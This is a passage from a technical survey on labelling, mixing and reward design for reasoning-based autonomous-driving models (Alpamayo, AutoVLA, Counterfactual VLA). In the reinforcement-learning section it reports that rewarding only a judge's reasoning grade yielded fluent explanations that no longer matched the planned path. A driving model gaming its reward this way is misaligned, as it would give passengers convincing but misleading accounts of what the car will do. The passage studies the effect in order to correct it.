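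On NVIDIA's own driving-reasoning benchmark, the general model GPT-5.5 scores 0.502 and the specialised Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433. The benchmark doesn't test labelling, so the models could rank differently as labellers, but the scores give no reason to assume that a specialised model writes better explanations. Alpamayo does have open weights and outputs without licence conditions, so a company can label its recordings on its own computers.

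A model that labels training data for later models can pass its mistakes on to them. *CASCADE* warns that model-written reasoning often contradicts the scene, and that repeatedly training on it could make models worse.

### What the quality scores measure

NVIDIA checked its automatic labels by having GPT-5 answer the true-or-false questions described earlier. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that this format limits the hallucinations that can occur when a model grades free-form text directly. For the truck that blocks part of the lane, the questions might be whether the car nudged left, whether a stopped truck was in its path, and whether the car nudged left because of the truck.

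People and GPT-5 evaluated the same set of automatic labels, and their verdicts matched 92% of the time. This figure depends on how many labels were good to begin with. If 90 of 100 labels are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time but finds no errors. Whether the judge is useful as a filter depends on the share of bad labels it catches.

GPT-5 also wrote labels of the same kind as those it judged. If it tends to mistake a queue for a row of parked cars, it may do so both when writing a label and when judging one. The human comparison would reveal some of these shared errors, but an overall agreement rate doesn't separate them from harmless disagreements.

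The other headline figure, a causal-relationship score 132.8% higher than that of free-form traces, is a relative gain. Rises from 10 to 23 points and from 40 to 93 would both produce roughly that percentage, so a developer can't tell from it how many structured labels are still wrong.

Neither number measures whether a label gives the driver's real reason. The human evaluators saw the same recording as the model and had to infer the reason too.

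NVIDIA argues that automatic labels don't have to be perfect, because causes in complicated scenes are ambiguous, human labels also contain errors, and the value of automatic labels lies in their quantity. This is a fair argument if the errors are random, since training on many examples tends to average them out, but it is weaker if they are systematic. For example, if the teacher model names the nearest visible vehicle whenever the true cause is hidden, training on more of its labels reinforces the same mistake.

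*CASCADE* offers a way to check labels without a model judge. Its annotators recorded actions, objects and causal links as separate entries with start and end times, so a program can compare a generated label with the human one entry by entry, and fluent wording doesn't affect the result. The method works only for the 2,066 clips that experts have annotated, so it can test a labelling system on a sample but can't check every label the system produces.

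### Discarding and selecting explanations

The simplest filter removes bad labels after a teacher model has written them. In *AutoDrive-R²*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2025) started with about 8,000 pairs of images and trajectories from nuScenes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the reasoning for each pair, and Qwen-VL-Max scored it. The researchers discarded texts with factual errors or contradictions and kept 6,000. They call these samples "manually annotated" in parts of the paper, although they describe a pipeline in which models both write and check the reasoning.

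The filter probably also discards a larger share of unusual scenes, because a teacher makes more mistakes in them. Those are the scenes where reasoning is supposed to help most, so a developer who uses such a filter should compare the discarded scenes with the ones that remain.

The filter also can't remove a problem that affects every text. Yuan and colleagues gave the writing model the correct trajectory and told it to produce an observation, a calculation, a safety check and a self-reflection. The prompt encouraged expressions such as "let me think", "wait" and "oh, I see". The paper presents an "aha moment" in which the trained model uses the same three expressions as it appears to notice and correct a mistake. The model may have learned to check its work or to write in the style of its training texts.

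Training on the 6,000 samples reduced the average distance error on nuScenes from 1.45 m to 0.27 m, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.19 m. When the researchers left the self-reflection step out of the training texts, the final error was 0.23 m. These tests don't isolate the filter's effect, because none of them included the 2,000 rejected texts in training. The best evidence that filtering matters is the MindDriver experiment described earlier, in which the planner did far worse with unfiltered text than with no text.

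In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) select reasoning texts by whether they help a model predict the recorded action, without using any judge.

They begin with texts made of several components, such as objects, goals and constraints, and randomly leave some components out. They then train one model to do two jobs. In the first, it sees the scene $C$ and writes a trace $Z$ and the action $A$, as it would while driving. In the second, it sees both the scene and the action, and writes only the trace. The second job produces several candidate traces for each recording, and each candidate receives a weight:

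$$w(Z)=\frac{p(Z,A\mid C)}{q(Z\mid C,A)}=p(A\mid C,Z)\times\frac{p(Z\mid C)}{q(Z\mid C,A)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability in the first job and $q$ is its probability in the second. The factor $p(A\mid C,Z)$ is high if the trace makes the recorded action easy to predict. The fraction is low if the model would write the trace only after seeing the action, so it penalises traces that rely on hindsight.

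Take three invented traces for a car that moves left around a truck:

| Trace | $p(A\mid C,Z)$ | $p(Z\mid C)$ | $q(Z\mid C,A)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck blocks part of the lane | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The street is sunny | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| The car will move 1.4 m left and then brake | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The method draws one trace at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the truck trace 60% of the time, the sunshine trace 32% and the precise forecast 8%. The researchers then train a new model on the chosen traces.

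On nuScenes, the model trained on all components had an average distance error of 0.73 m and a collision rate of 0.38%. With randomly chosen components the figures were 0.72 m and 0.35%, and with selected ones 0.68 m and 0.30%. The improvement is small but appears in both measures. Compared with no reasoning, training on all components reduced collisions but slightly increased the distance error, which suggests that some of the text was a distraction.

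The selection is also fairly mild. In a separate test on robot navigation, the researchers added subjective remarks about the weather. The method removed these remarks more often than any other component, but they remained in about 37% of the selected traces.

A trace can predict the action without explaining it. For example, "The car is already drifting left" may predict a leftward path better than any mention of the truck. The method could therefore favour traces that restate the car's motion. It also doesn't check whether a trace is true, so it can complement a factual check but not replace one.

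### Hours, tokens and money

Few developers publish how much labor their driving labels require, but *CASCADE* reports 30 minutes to two hours of expert work for each 20-second clip. Its annotators and reviewers worked about 1,500 hours in total, or about 44 minutes per finished clip, plus 300 hours of training. However, these annotations contain far more detail than a label that gives a single decision and its causes. The team also looked through about 4,000 recordings by hand to find the first 1,000 worth annotating.

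Other kinds of video labelling give a rough idea of a faster pace. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked errors in robot videos and took a mean of 8 minutes per clip for each pass. In *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025), writing a question, an answer and a rationale took half an hour. Two people then spent 18 minutes each checking the result, so checking took more total time than writing.

Suppose a team has 700,000 driving clips and wants people to label 10% of them, at an assumed 10 minutes each:

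$$70{,}000 \times 10\ \text{min} = 700{,}000\ \text{min} \approx 11{,}700\ \text{hours}$$

Twenty people working 35 hours a week would need about 17 weeks. Having a second annotator spend 5 minutes checking each label adds 5,800 hours, and auditing 15% of the labels at the same speed adds about 900 more. At CASCADE's pace, the whole job would take about 51,000 hours. Some companies label even more samples by hand. XCoT-VLA's 3.62 million samples, for example, include 200,000 labelled by humans.

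The teacher model would label the remaining 630,000 clips. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of software agents that learn from tutorial videos, reports that annotating one video took about 134,000 input tokens and 8,550 output tokens and cost $0.252, which matches prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A short driving clip needs far fewer tokens, but NVIDIA's published procedure doesn't include token counts, so the counts below for the commercial model are assumptions.

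The lowest cost estimate uses figures from *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026), which describes labelling robot videos with a small open model at $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.52 per million output tokens. The estimates for human labour use a rate of $25 an hour.

| Work | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People write 70,000 labels | 10 minutes each | 11,700 hours, or $292,000 |
| People check and audit them | 5 minutes per check, 15% audited | 6,700 hours, or $168,000 |
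| Commercial model writes 630,000 labels, short version | 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens each | $14,000 |
| Commercial model writes 630,000 labels, several steps | 30,000 input and 5,000 output tokens each | $55,000 |
| Small open model writes 630,000 labels | 8,200 input and 150 output tokens each | $720 |

Before any checking, a human label costs about $4.17, and a label from a commercial model costs between 2 and 9 cents. Even large errors in the assumptions wouldn't close that gap. Output tokens deserve the most attention in a real budget, because they cost eight times as much as input tokens and a model that reasons at length before answering can use thousands of them.

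Automatic checks add to the cost of labelling. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) estimates that labelling long first-person videos cost about $3,900, with more spent on writing the questions and repeatedly verifying the answers against the video than on describing the footage.

NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 2 Super can shorten annotation "from months to days". This is plausible for writing the labels, since the human work amounts to 17 weeks and a model can process many clips in parallel. But the company gives no timings, and its claim doesn't cover human review. If people spent two minutes on each of the 630,000 automatic labels, the review would take 21,000 hours, more than writing and checking the 70,000 human labels. Without review, about 95,000 faulty explanations would go into training, if reviewers would have rejected or corrected 15% of the labels, as they did in nuReasoning.

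## Combining reasoning-labelled and trajectory-only samples in training

Every hour of recorded driving comes with a trajectory, but reasoning traces have to be produced separately. *Alpamayo-R1* describes 80,000 hours of driving and 700,000 segments with structured traces. For *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) had about 11.6 million 20-second clips and produced reasoning for about 200,000 samples.

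Money explains only part of this gap. At the earlier estimate of 2 to 9 cents per automatic label, labelling all 11.6 million clips would cost roughly $230,000 to $1 million before any checking, which a large company could afford. But most clips contain no decision worth explaining, and more unchecked labels mean more errors. *XCoT-VLA* nevertheless labels its whole training set, which is easier because its traces are so short. According to the paper, rules generated 320,000 of the labels, all for lane changes, and most of the rest are automatic.

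Unlabelled recordings are useful because planners need variety. NVIDIA trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of driving data for the same number of steps. With 100,000 segments, minADE6 over six seconds was 1.111 m, or 1.016 m if training stopped before overfitting. It was 0.880 m with 500,000 segments and 0.874 m with two million. By this measure, 700,000 labelled segments might almost be enough on their own. However, an average over ordinary driving is a poor measure of performance in rare scenes, and the larger sets might have gained more from longer training.

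### The objective with and without a trace

Let $x$ be the model's input, $z$ the reasoning trace and $\tau$ the trajectory. For a reasoning-labelled sample, training maximises

$$\log p(z,\tau\mid x)=\log p(z\mid x)+\log p(\tau\mid x,z)$$

The first term rewards the model for generating the given trace, and the second rewards it for predicting the recorded trajectory with that trace in its context. Each term is a sum over tokens.

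A trajectory-only sample has no $z$. Probability theory then requires a sum over every trace the model could have written:

$$\log p(\tau\mid x)=\log\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(\tau\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the model could write only two traces for the stopped-truck scene. It writes "a truck blocks the lane" with probability 0.6 and "the road is clear" with probability 0.4. The recorded path to the left has probability 0.5 after the first trace and 0.05 after the second, so its total probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The truck trace contributes 0.30 of that total, so raising the total would make the model more likely to mention the truck. In principle, a recording without a reasoning label can still teach a model which reasons go with which paths.

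Real models can write far too many texts for anyone to compute this sum. Developers usually insert an empty trace, $\varnothing$, and maximise

$$\log p(\varnothing\mid x)+\log p(\tau\mid x,\varnothing)$$

For trajectory-only samples, some methods drop the loss term for the reasoning text and train the model to plan without it. This doesn't directly teach the model how a reasoning trace should affect the trajectory, so planning with reasoning benefits only through the weights it shares with planning without reasoning, for example through better image features.

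Ganai and colleagues stay closer to the full sum. Their method rests on a lower bound that needs only a few sampled traces:

$$\log p(\tau\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x,\tau)}\left[\log\frac{p(z,\tau\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,\tau)}\right]$$

$q$ proposes traces from the scene and the recorded path. In the example, if $q$ proposes the truck trace 90% of the time, the bound is −1.150, close to the true value of −1.139. Averaging several proposals inside the logarithm brings the bound at least as close. The trace weights in the previous section come from this calculation. Since $q$ needs no other input, it could also generate traces for unlabelled recordings. Ganai and colleagues didn't test this because their recordings already had generated text.

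### Stages, pools and answer modes

The simplest arrangement is to train in stages. NVIDIA first trained Alpamayo-R1 to output trajectories using the full collection, then fine-tuned it on the labelled clips. Text can't interfere with the first stage, and a team can reuse the pretrained model for several label formats. However, the second stage may erode what the model learned in the first, because the labelled clips all contain a decision and most ordinary driving doesn't.

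Staged training also complicates comparisons, because the second stage adds more trajectory training as well as reasoning text. When NVIDIA fine-tuned on only the trajectories from the labelled clips, minADE6 fell from 0.996 to 0.971 m in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.977 to 0.976 m in the 3-billion-parameter model. A fair test of reasoning has to compare against the second figure in each pair.

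*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a staged method in which the unlabelled data also helps produce the labels. The researchers pretrain a model with the reasoning slot left empty, then keep two copies of it. One copy stays frozen and proposes candidate trajectories, which become part of the compact reasoning that the other is trained to produce. Nobody has to write explanations, but the reasoning isn't readable text.

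Developers can also mix reasoning-labelled and trajectory-only samples in the same batches. This protects against forgetting because the model keeps training on trajectory-only samples, but developers have to choose the ratio of the two.

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a different answer format for each kind of sample. Answers without reasoning start with a short fixed phrase saying that reasoning is not needed, followed by the trajectory. Answers with reasoning start with a different phrase, followed by a scene description, the important objects, their likely intentions, a decision and the trajectory. The model generates the opening phrase itself, and this phrase determines whether reasoning follows.

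Zhou and colleagues' supervised data can teach a model to produce trajectories with or without reasoning, but it gives little guidance on when to use each format. For nuPlan, their largest set of real-world driving data, they randomly chose which scenes to label with reasoning, so nothing in the images indicates which format is expected. They left that choice to later reinforcement learning.

A developer can also create both formats from the same scenes. *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs every scene with two answers, one with reasoning and one without. *Think or Not?* (2025), which concerns general vision-language models, describes "thought dropout", which randomly replaces some reasoning traces with blank ones during training. This takes very little code, but it hides labels that someone has already paid for.

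The most controlled comparison of such arrangements used robot arms. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) held the demonstrations, reasoning traces and computing budget constant across training recipes. One recipe first trained the model to write traces, then trained it to output only actions. Another used half of each batch for traces and half for actions, so no answer contained both. A dropout recipe put the trace and action in one sequence but left the trace out of some examples. All three models skip the traces at run time, as nuReasoning's model does in driving.

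On the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, dropout reached about 90% success, roughly the same as a model that wrote its reasoning every time. Learning the reasoning traces first improved success by 5.4 points over a model without reasoning, and the half-and-half batches helped less. On a real arm, learning the traces first beat dropout. The simulated results suggest that a model learns more when a reason and its action are in the same sequence than when they are only in the same batch, but the reversal on the real arm makes it hard to recommend one method for cars.

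### AutoVLA as the data grows

AutoVLA has a 3-billion-parameter backbone and outputs ten trajectory tokens, each covering half a second. Its training sets contain these shares of reasoning-labelled samples:

| Dataset | Training samples | With reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 166,300 | 45,600 | 27% |
| nuScenes | 19,000 | 2,900 | 15% |
| Waymo end-to-end | 23,800 | 7,200 | 30% |
| CARLA (simulated) | 274,500 | 53,200 | 19% |

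Zhou and colleagues trained models on 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and all 185,000 samples from nuPlan and nuScenes, either with trajectories only or with reasoning added. On the nuPlan test, the models trained with reasoning had no advantage in PDM score or collisions when there were fewer than 50,000 samples. With more data they did better, and the one trained on all 185,000 samples scored 80.5 before reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that structured reasoning is hard to learn from few examples. If the share of samples with reasoning labels was the same at every size, the smallest set had only about 2,600 reasoning traces.

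Their results on other tests don't fit a simple threshold. Higher rater scores are better:

| Test | Trajectories only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, average distance error | 0.71 m | 0.70 m |
| nuScenes, collisions (UniAD protocol) | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| nuScenes, collisions (ST-P3 protocol) | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| Waymo rater score, front camera only | 6.94 | 7.13 |
| Waymo rater score, several cameras | 7.24 | 7.28 |
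| Waymo rater score, several cameras, pretrained on nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.41 | 7.45 |

On nuScenes, reasoning either increases or reduces collisions, depending on how they are counted. On Waymo, reasoning helped even though the training set had fewer than 24,000 samples, perhaps because Waymo selected difficult scenes. It helped most when the model had one camera and no pretraining, cutting the five-second ADE from 3.60 to 3.19 m. With more cameras and pretraining, reasoning changed the ADE by at most a millimetre.

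Pretraining on the other two datasets raised the trajectory-only Waymo score by 0.17, almost four times the gain from adding reasoning to the multi-camera model. A team with little data of its own may therefore do better to look for more recordings before writing explanations.

### Counterfactual VLA: labelling the model's own mistakes

Zhou and colleagues labelled random scenes. Peng and colleagues instead used their model's errors to decide where an explanation was worth having.

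Their model is similar to Alpamayo-R1 in size and input. It first lists meta-actions with times, such as keeping speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerating. It can then output the trajectory directly, or first write a short reflection on what is wrong with the list and correct it.

Training starts with the 11.6 million trajectory-only clips. The researchers then add 801,000 samples with meta-actions, which a program derives from the recorded motion. The resulting model plans each of these scenes twice, first with its own meta-actions and then with the correct ones, producing six trajectories each time. A scene qualifies for a reflection if the best trajectory from the first attempt is off by more than 0.5 m and the second attempt does better.

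For example, a scene with errors of 1.4 m and 0.6 m qualifies, because the model can drive the right manoeuvre but chose the wrong one. A scene with 1.4 m and 1.5 m doesn't qualify, because a better choice of manoeuvre wouldn't help. Neither does one with 0.4 m and 0.2 m, because the model is already accurate enough. The rule is fairly loose because it sets no minimum improvement. A scene with 0.52 m and 0.51 m also qualifies, and with six random trajectories per attempt, a difference that small can easily be chance.

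The idea behind the filter is sound. Supplying the correct meta-actions cut minADE6 from 0.84 to 0.48 m across the validation set, which implies that much of the error came from choosing the wrong manoeuvre. The model's trajectory depended heavily on meta-actions even though over 90% of its training samples had none. This eases the worry that a model trained mostly without text might learn to ignore it.

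For each qualifying scene, a teacher model receives the predicted and the correct meta-actions and explains in at most 80 words why the prediction is worse, without revealing that it was given the answer. The training sequence contains the faulty meta-action list, the reflection, the corrected list and the trajectory. The loss excludes the faulty list so that the model doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

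The table compares models without route information. "Mean ADE" is the average over all six trajectories.

| Training | minADE6 | Mean ADE | Scenes with a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m | – |
| Meta-actions added | 0.841 m | 1.622 m | – |
| Selected scenes repeated, without reflections | 0.791 m | 1.504 m | – |
| Reflections added | 0.765 m | 1.561 m | 15% |
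| Reflections from a second round | 0.765 m | 1.503 m | 8% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.6% compares the first row with the fourth. The third row, where the selected scenes were repeated without reflections, better shows the effect of the text. Repetition alone achieved two-thirds of the reduction in minADE6 relative to the meta-action model, and its mean ADE was lower than with first-round reflections. Selecting the right scenes therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as adding reflections to them.

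Peng and colleagues also wrote reflections for every meta-action scene and compared the two models, this time with route information:

| Scenes with reflections in training | minADE6 | Mean ADE | Reflections when tested | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected only | 0.671 m | 1.457 m | 22% | 126 tokens |
| All | 0.681 m | 1.419 m | 67% | 191 tokens |

The researchers conclude that labelling every sample dilutes the useful examples with redundant or noisy ones. Plausibly, this happens because the first plan needs no correction in most scenes, yet the model learns to reflect on it anyway and sometimes replaces a good plan with a bad one. When they forced the model without route information to reflect in every scene, its minADE6 rose from 0.765 to 0.932 m, and its edited meta-actions matched the recording less well than its first ones.

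The filter improves accuracy by only 1 cm, and only for the best of six trajectories. The mean is 4 cm worse, and a car drives only one trajectory. The clearer benefit is that the filtered model needed about a quarter as many labels and wrote a third as many reflections, with roughly equal accuracy.

Reflections also go out of date. In the second round, the researchers ran the improved model, found its remaining mistakes and labelled those. Training with only the new reflections gave a mean ADE of 1.390 m with route information. Keeping the old ones as well raised it to 1.441 m and increased the share of scenes with a reflection from 12% to 30%.

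### Why removing the trajectory-only data causes overfitting

Peng and colleagues tried several mixtures of their trajectory-only, meta-action and reflection sets in the last training stage. Removing the trajectory-only set made the model overfit quickly, and repeating the smaller sets also eventually made it worse.

The sample counts help explain this. Their standard run has 300,000 steps of 64 samples each, or 19.2 million samples. The table assumes that every mixture was trained for this long and that each trajectory-only clip supplies one sample.

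| Copies of each set (trajectory-only / meta-action / reflection) | Reflections in the pool | Times the model sees each reflection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 1 | 20% | 19 | Overfits rapidly |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.6% | 1.5 | Lowest error |
| 1 / 2 / 10 | 13% | 13 | Worse |
| 1 / 10 / 10 | 9% | 9 | Worse |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 50% | 48 | Worse |

Without the trajectory-only data, the model trains on the same million samples about 19 times, and the reflection scenes are a subset of the meta-action scenes. It can reduce its training loss by memorising what happened in each scene. In the natural mixture, it trains on most samples only once or twice.

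Peng and colleagues instead emphasise that the large set exposes the planner to the variety of real driving. Their experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. A much shorter run on the labelled data alone would help, because it would remove most of the repetition without restoring the variety. Alpamayo-R1's second stage used only labelled segments and still lowered the error, so training on labelled data alone isn't necessarily harmful.

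### How much of the loss is text

In a plain language-model loss, every token counts equally, so longer explanations take a larger share of the training signal. With $n_z$ reasoning tokens and $n_\tau$ trajectory tokens, the share of text is

$$\frac{n_z}{n_z+n_\tau}$$

Alpamayo-R1 has 128 trajectory tokens, and its timing test uses 40 reasoning tokens, so reasoning makes up 24% of the total (40/168). With 400 reasoning tokens, the share would be 76% (400/528). That length is realistic for staged explanations, since Zhou and colleagues let their teacher model write up to 700 tokens.

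Trajectory-only samples lower text's share of tokens across the pool. If only 10% of samples have a 400-token trace, text again makes up 24% of all tokens. A developer who thinks text's share is too large and is hurting planning can therefore shorten the traces, label fewer samples or change the loss weights. Multiplying the trajectory loss by 400/128, about 3.1, would give text and trajectory equal total weight in a labelled sample with a 400-token trace.

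The averaging method also affects how much each trajectory token contributes to the loss. If the training code averages the loss within each sample, a trajectory token has a weight of 1/128 in an unlabelled sample but only 1/528 in a sample with a 400-token reasoning trace. Trajectory tokens in labelled scenes therefore get about a quarter of the weight, although these are often the scenes the developer cares about most.

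The share of training tokens that are reasoning text is only a rough guide to how much that text influences the model. A model soon learns the fixed phrases in a template, which then contribute little to the gradient. In Alpamayo-R1, the action expert that generates the final trajectory also has a separate loss, and NVIDIA prevents that loss from changing the backbone. Too much reasoning text could harm the trajectory only indirectly, through the features that the backbone supplies to the action expert.

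A high share of text isn't always harmful. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the longest traces gave the lowest errors, but the text was derived from a planner's calculations, so learning it was partly learning to plan.

In a sample with a 400-token reasoning trace, AutoVLA's ten trajectory tokens would make up only 2.4% of the plain loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loss averaged over the trajectory tokens alone, which raises their share to about 51%. They also multiplied the whole loss of each reasoning-labelled sample by 40. Labelled samples make up 26% of the combined nuPlan and nuScenes data, but this factor gives them 93% of the total sample weight. It also amplifies labelling errors, which human checkers found in 11% of 3,000 traces.

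Peng and colleagues gave meta-action and reflection tokens ten times the weight of trajectory tokens. Raising only the trajectory weight made planning worse. Doubling the reflection weight to 20 increased the share of scenes with a reflection from 15% to 23% but slightly reduced accuracy. With the chosen weights, the trajectory contributes only about 1% of the loss in a typical meta-action sample. Planning didn't suffer, probably because 92% of the training samples contain only a trajectory.

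### Tested ratios and habits

The natural mixture and the 1:10:10 weights in Counterfactual VLA each outperformed a few alternatives, on one company's data and with one model design. Most other numbers were set by convention or by what data was available. Zhou and colleagues published no comparison of their factor of 40 with other values, and their labelled shares of 15 to 30% depended on how many traces they generated or could convert from an existing dataset. Luo and colleagues' one-to-one pairing follows from writing two answers per scene. NVIDIA's recommendation of about 10% human-verified labels concerns label quality and isn't a tested mixing ratio.

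None of these projects held the recordings and training steps fixed while varying the labelled share over a wide range, such as 1% to 100%. Peng and colleagues came closest when they compared labelling selected scenes with labelling all of them, but this changed which scenes had labels as well as how many.

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to detect a bad mixture from its symptoms. The clearest is trajectory error rising on unseen scenes while the training loss keeps falling, which suggests training repeats the labelled samples too often. If the model writes more reasoning but plans no better, the text probably has too much weight. Testing on ordinary scenes with the reasoning switched off shows whether the model has become worse since pretraining. The developer should also report the error of a single trajectory or the mean error of several, because minADE6 can improve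 while the typical plan gets worse.

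## Rewarding good reasoning, matching actions and safe trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to reproduce the samples, however a developer mixes them. The model therefore copies errors in the labels, and it may memorise common explanations that don't fit new scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* describes two further faults, which better labels alone wouldn't remove.

The model can invent causes or miss real ones, because the loss rewards the expected next word whether or not it matches the images. At one construction site, NVIDIA's fine-tuned model wrote that the car was following a red car in a straightforward scene, and didn't mention the barriers the car had to avoid.

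The text can also contradict the path. At a stop sign, the model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but on the planned path it stopped halfway and never moved off. When Foutter and colleagues tested their own fine-tuned model, the path matched the stated manoeuvre in only 60% of outputs.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning always puts the correct trace before the trajectory, so the model never practises planning from its own text, which it must do in the car. In reinforcement learning, the model writes both the trace and the trajectory and is rewarded according to how good they are.

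### A grade, a match and a penalty

NVIDIA uses another large model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or its own Cosmos-Reason, to grade the driving model's reasoning, and the grade serves as the reward. The grading model receives the latest camera images, the reference trace from the dataset and the driving model's own trace. It gives 5 if the behaviour and causes fully match the reference, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and 0 if the trace is unrelated to the reference or contradicts it. NVIDIA argues that such models can reliably check a driving explanation even if they struggle to write one.

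The judge still grades against a labeled reference trace, so if the reference names the wrong cause, a trace that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that names the right cause. This reward can reduce invented causes, but it can't correct errors repeated across the labels.

A model judge may also have little effect. In *OpenREAD* (2025), training with the judge as the only reward raised accuracy on questions about driving scenes from 51.4% to 52.0%. A reward for similar wording lowered accuracy because it often missed contradictions. A weighted combination of the two worked better than either alone.

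A program computes NVIDIA's consistency reward without a judge. It converts the planned trajectory into meta-actions, extracts the intended manoeuvre from the reasoning text and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Text without a recognisable manoeuvre, such as "be careful", also gets 0. The program does not check whether the stated cause is correct or whether the trajectory matches the recorded path.

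The trajectory reward penalises distance from the recorded path $w$, collisions, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. With positive weights $\lambda$, it is

$$r_{\text{traj}}=-\lambda_1\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert^2-\lambda_2\,[\text{collision}]-\lambda_3\,\text{jerk}$$

### Four outputs for the stopped truck

In GRPO, the amount by which an output's total reward $r_i$ exceeds the average of its group of $K$ outputs is called its advantage:

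$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j$$

In this invented example, the model produces four outputs for the stopped truck. The full reward is the grade divided by five, plus the match, minus a path penalty of 0.1 for a small deviation from the recorded path or 1.0 for hitting the truck. The last three columns give the advantages, first with only some of the rewards and then with all of them.

| Text | Path | Grade ÷ 5 | Match | Penalty | Grade only | Grade and match | All three |
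|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge left around the truck | Passes it on the left | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.35 |
| Nudge left around the truck | Goes straight and hits it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Keep lane, the road is clear | Goes straight and hits it | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.35 |
| Keep lane, the road is clear | Passes it on the left | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

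If only the reasoning grade is rewarded, training favours an output that describes the truck and then hits it as much as one that describes the truck and passes it safely. Adding a reward for actions that match the reasoning fixes this, but training then slightly favours the output that describes a clear road and crashes. With all three rewards, only the output that describes the truck and passes it safely has a positive advantage. A safe path with the wrong text still scores lower than a crash with matching text, so the reward weights must be chosen carefully.

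Each advantage applies to the whole output. GRPO has no way of knowing whether the text or the path was at fault.

NVIDIA's version turns the advantages into weights that add up to 1:

$$\frac{\exp(\beta A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta A_j)}$$

With $\beta=1$ and all three rewards, the first output gets 67% of the weight, and a larger $\beta$ would give it more. Another term penalises the model for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version, which limits the damage from a flawed reward.

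Other versions divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the DriveMind study, uses one of these versions, and its unsuccessful GRPO test is discussed later. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.54, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.46. Small and perhaps meaningless differences in reward then affect training as strongly as large ones. The NoRD model, also discussed later, uses a modified formula.

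If all outputs for a scene get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, since each scene needs several outputs and several calls to the judge. NVIDIA therefore looks for scenes where the model's probabilities don't match the rewards, for example where its most likely output scores worst, and mixes them with a similar number of random scenes.

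### Better explanations with worse driving

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on structured traces. The scores are for the most likely of six outputs per scene.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
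| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding reasoning alone greatly improved the explanations, but the planned path moved further from the recorded one and matched the text less often. NVIDIA attributes this to fluent explanations that have no causal connection to the action. Training may also cause the mismatch more simply, by correcting the text but not the path. For example, if a model that wrote "keep lane" at a construction site and planned a straight path learns to write "nudge right" but still plans the straight path, its explanation improves but no longer matches the path.

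Although driving got worse on some measures, close encounters fell from 6.9% to 5.8%. The reasoning grade alone doesn't reveal the problem, because the next model in the table also scored 4.5 but had an ADE 27 cm lower. The model trained only for reasoning would have given passengers explanations that were more convincing than before fine-tuning ended, but less reliable as guides to what the car was about to do.

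Adding the consistency reward reduced ADE to 1.92 m, although neither it nor the reasoning reward measures distance from the recorded path. The likely explanation is that the reasoning reward brought the text closer to the recorded driver's decision, and the consistency reward brought the path closer to the text. This fits the earlier DriveMA result, where supplying the correct decision cut the final error by more than a metre. However, NVIDIA's comparison doesn't include a run with only the consistency reward or only a trajectory reward, so it can't show whether the text was necessary for the gain.

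The safety reward then cut close encounters to 3.7% at almost no cost to the other scores.

The grade and consistency columns report the same quantities that training rewarded, so the gains there mainly show that the optimisation worked. ADE is better evidence in the second and third rows, where no reward measured the path's accuracy. NVIDIA uses the trajectory tokens for reinforcement learning, but a separate action expert generates the path in the car, so a developer should measure consistency again on the action expert's paths.

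### Better driving without better explanations

Foutter and colleagues found the opposite case, in which the trajectory improved without a better explanation, when they compared Alpamayo 1.5 before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator read both versions' explanations for 200 scenes and judged whether they had changed and whether they fitted the scene. Sideways error fell most reliably where the new explanation was better, but it also often fell where the explanation was unchanged or worse. The evidence is thin, with one annotator and 200 scenes divided among six categories, and the researchers call the connection inconclusive.

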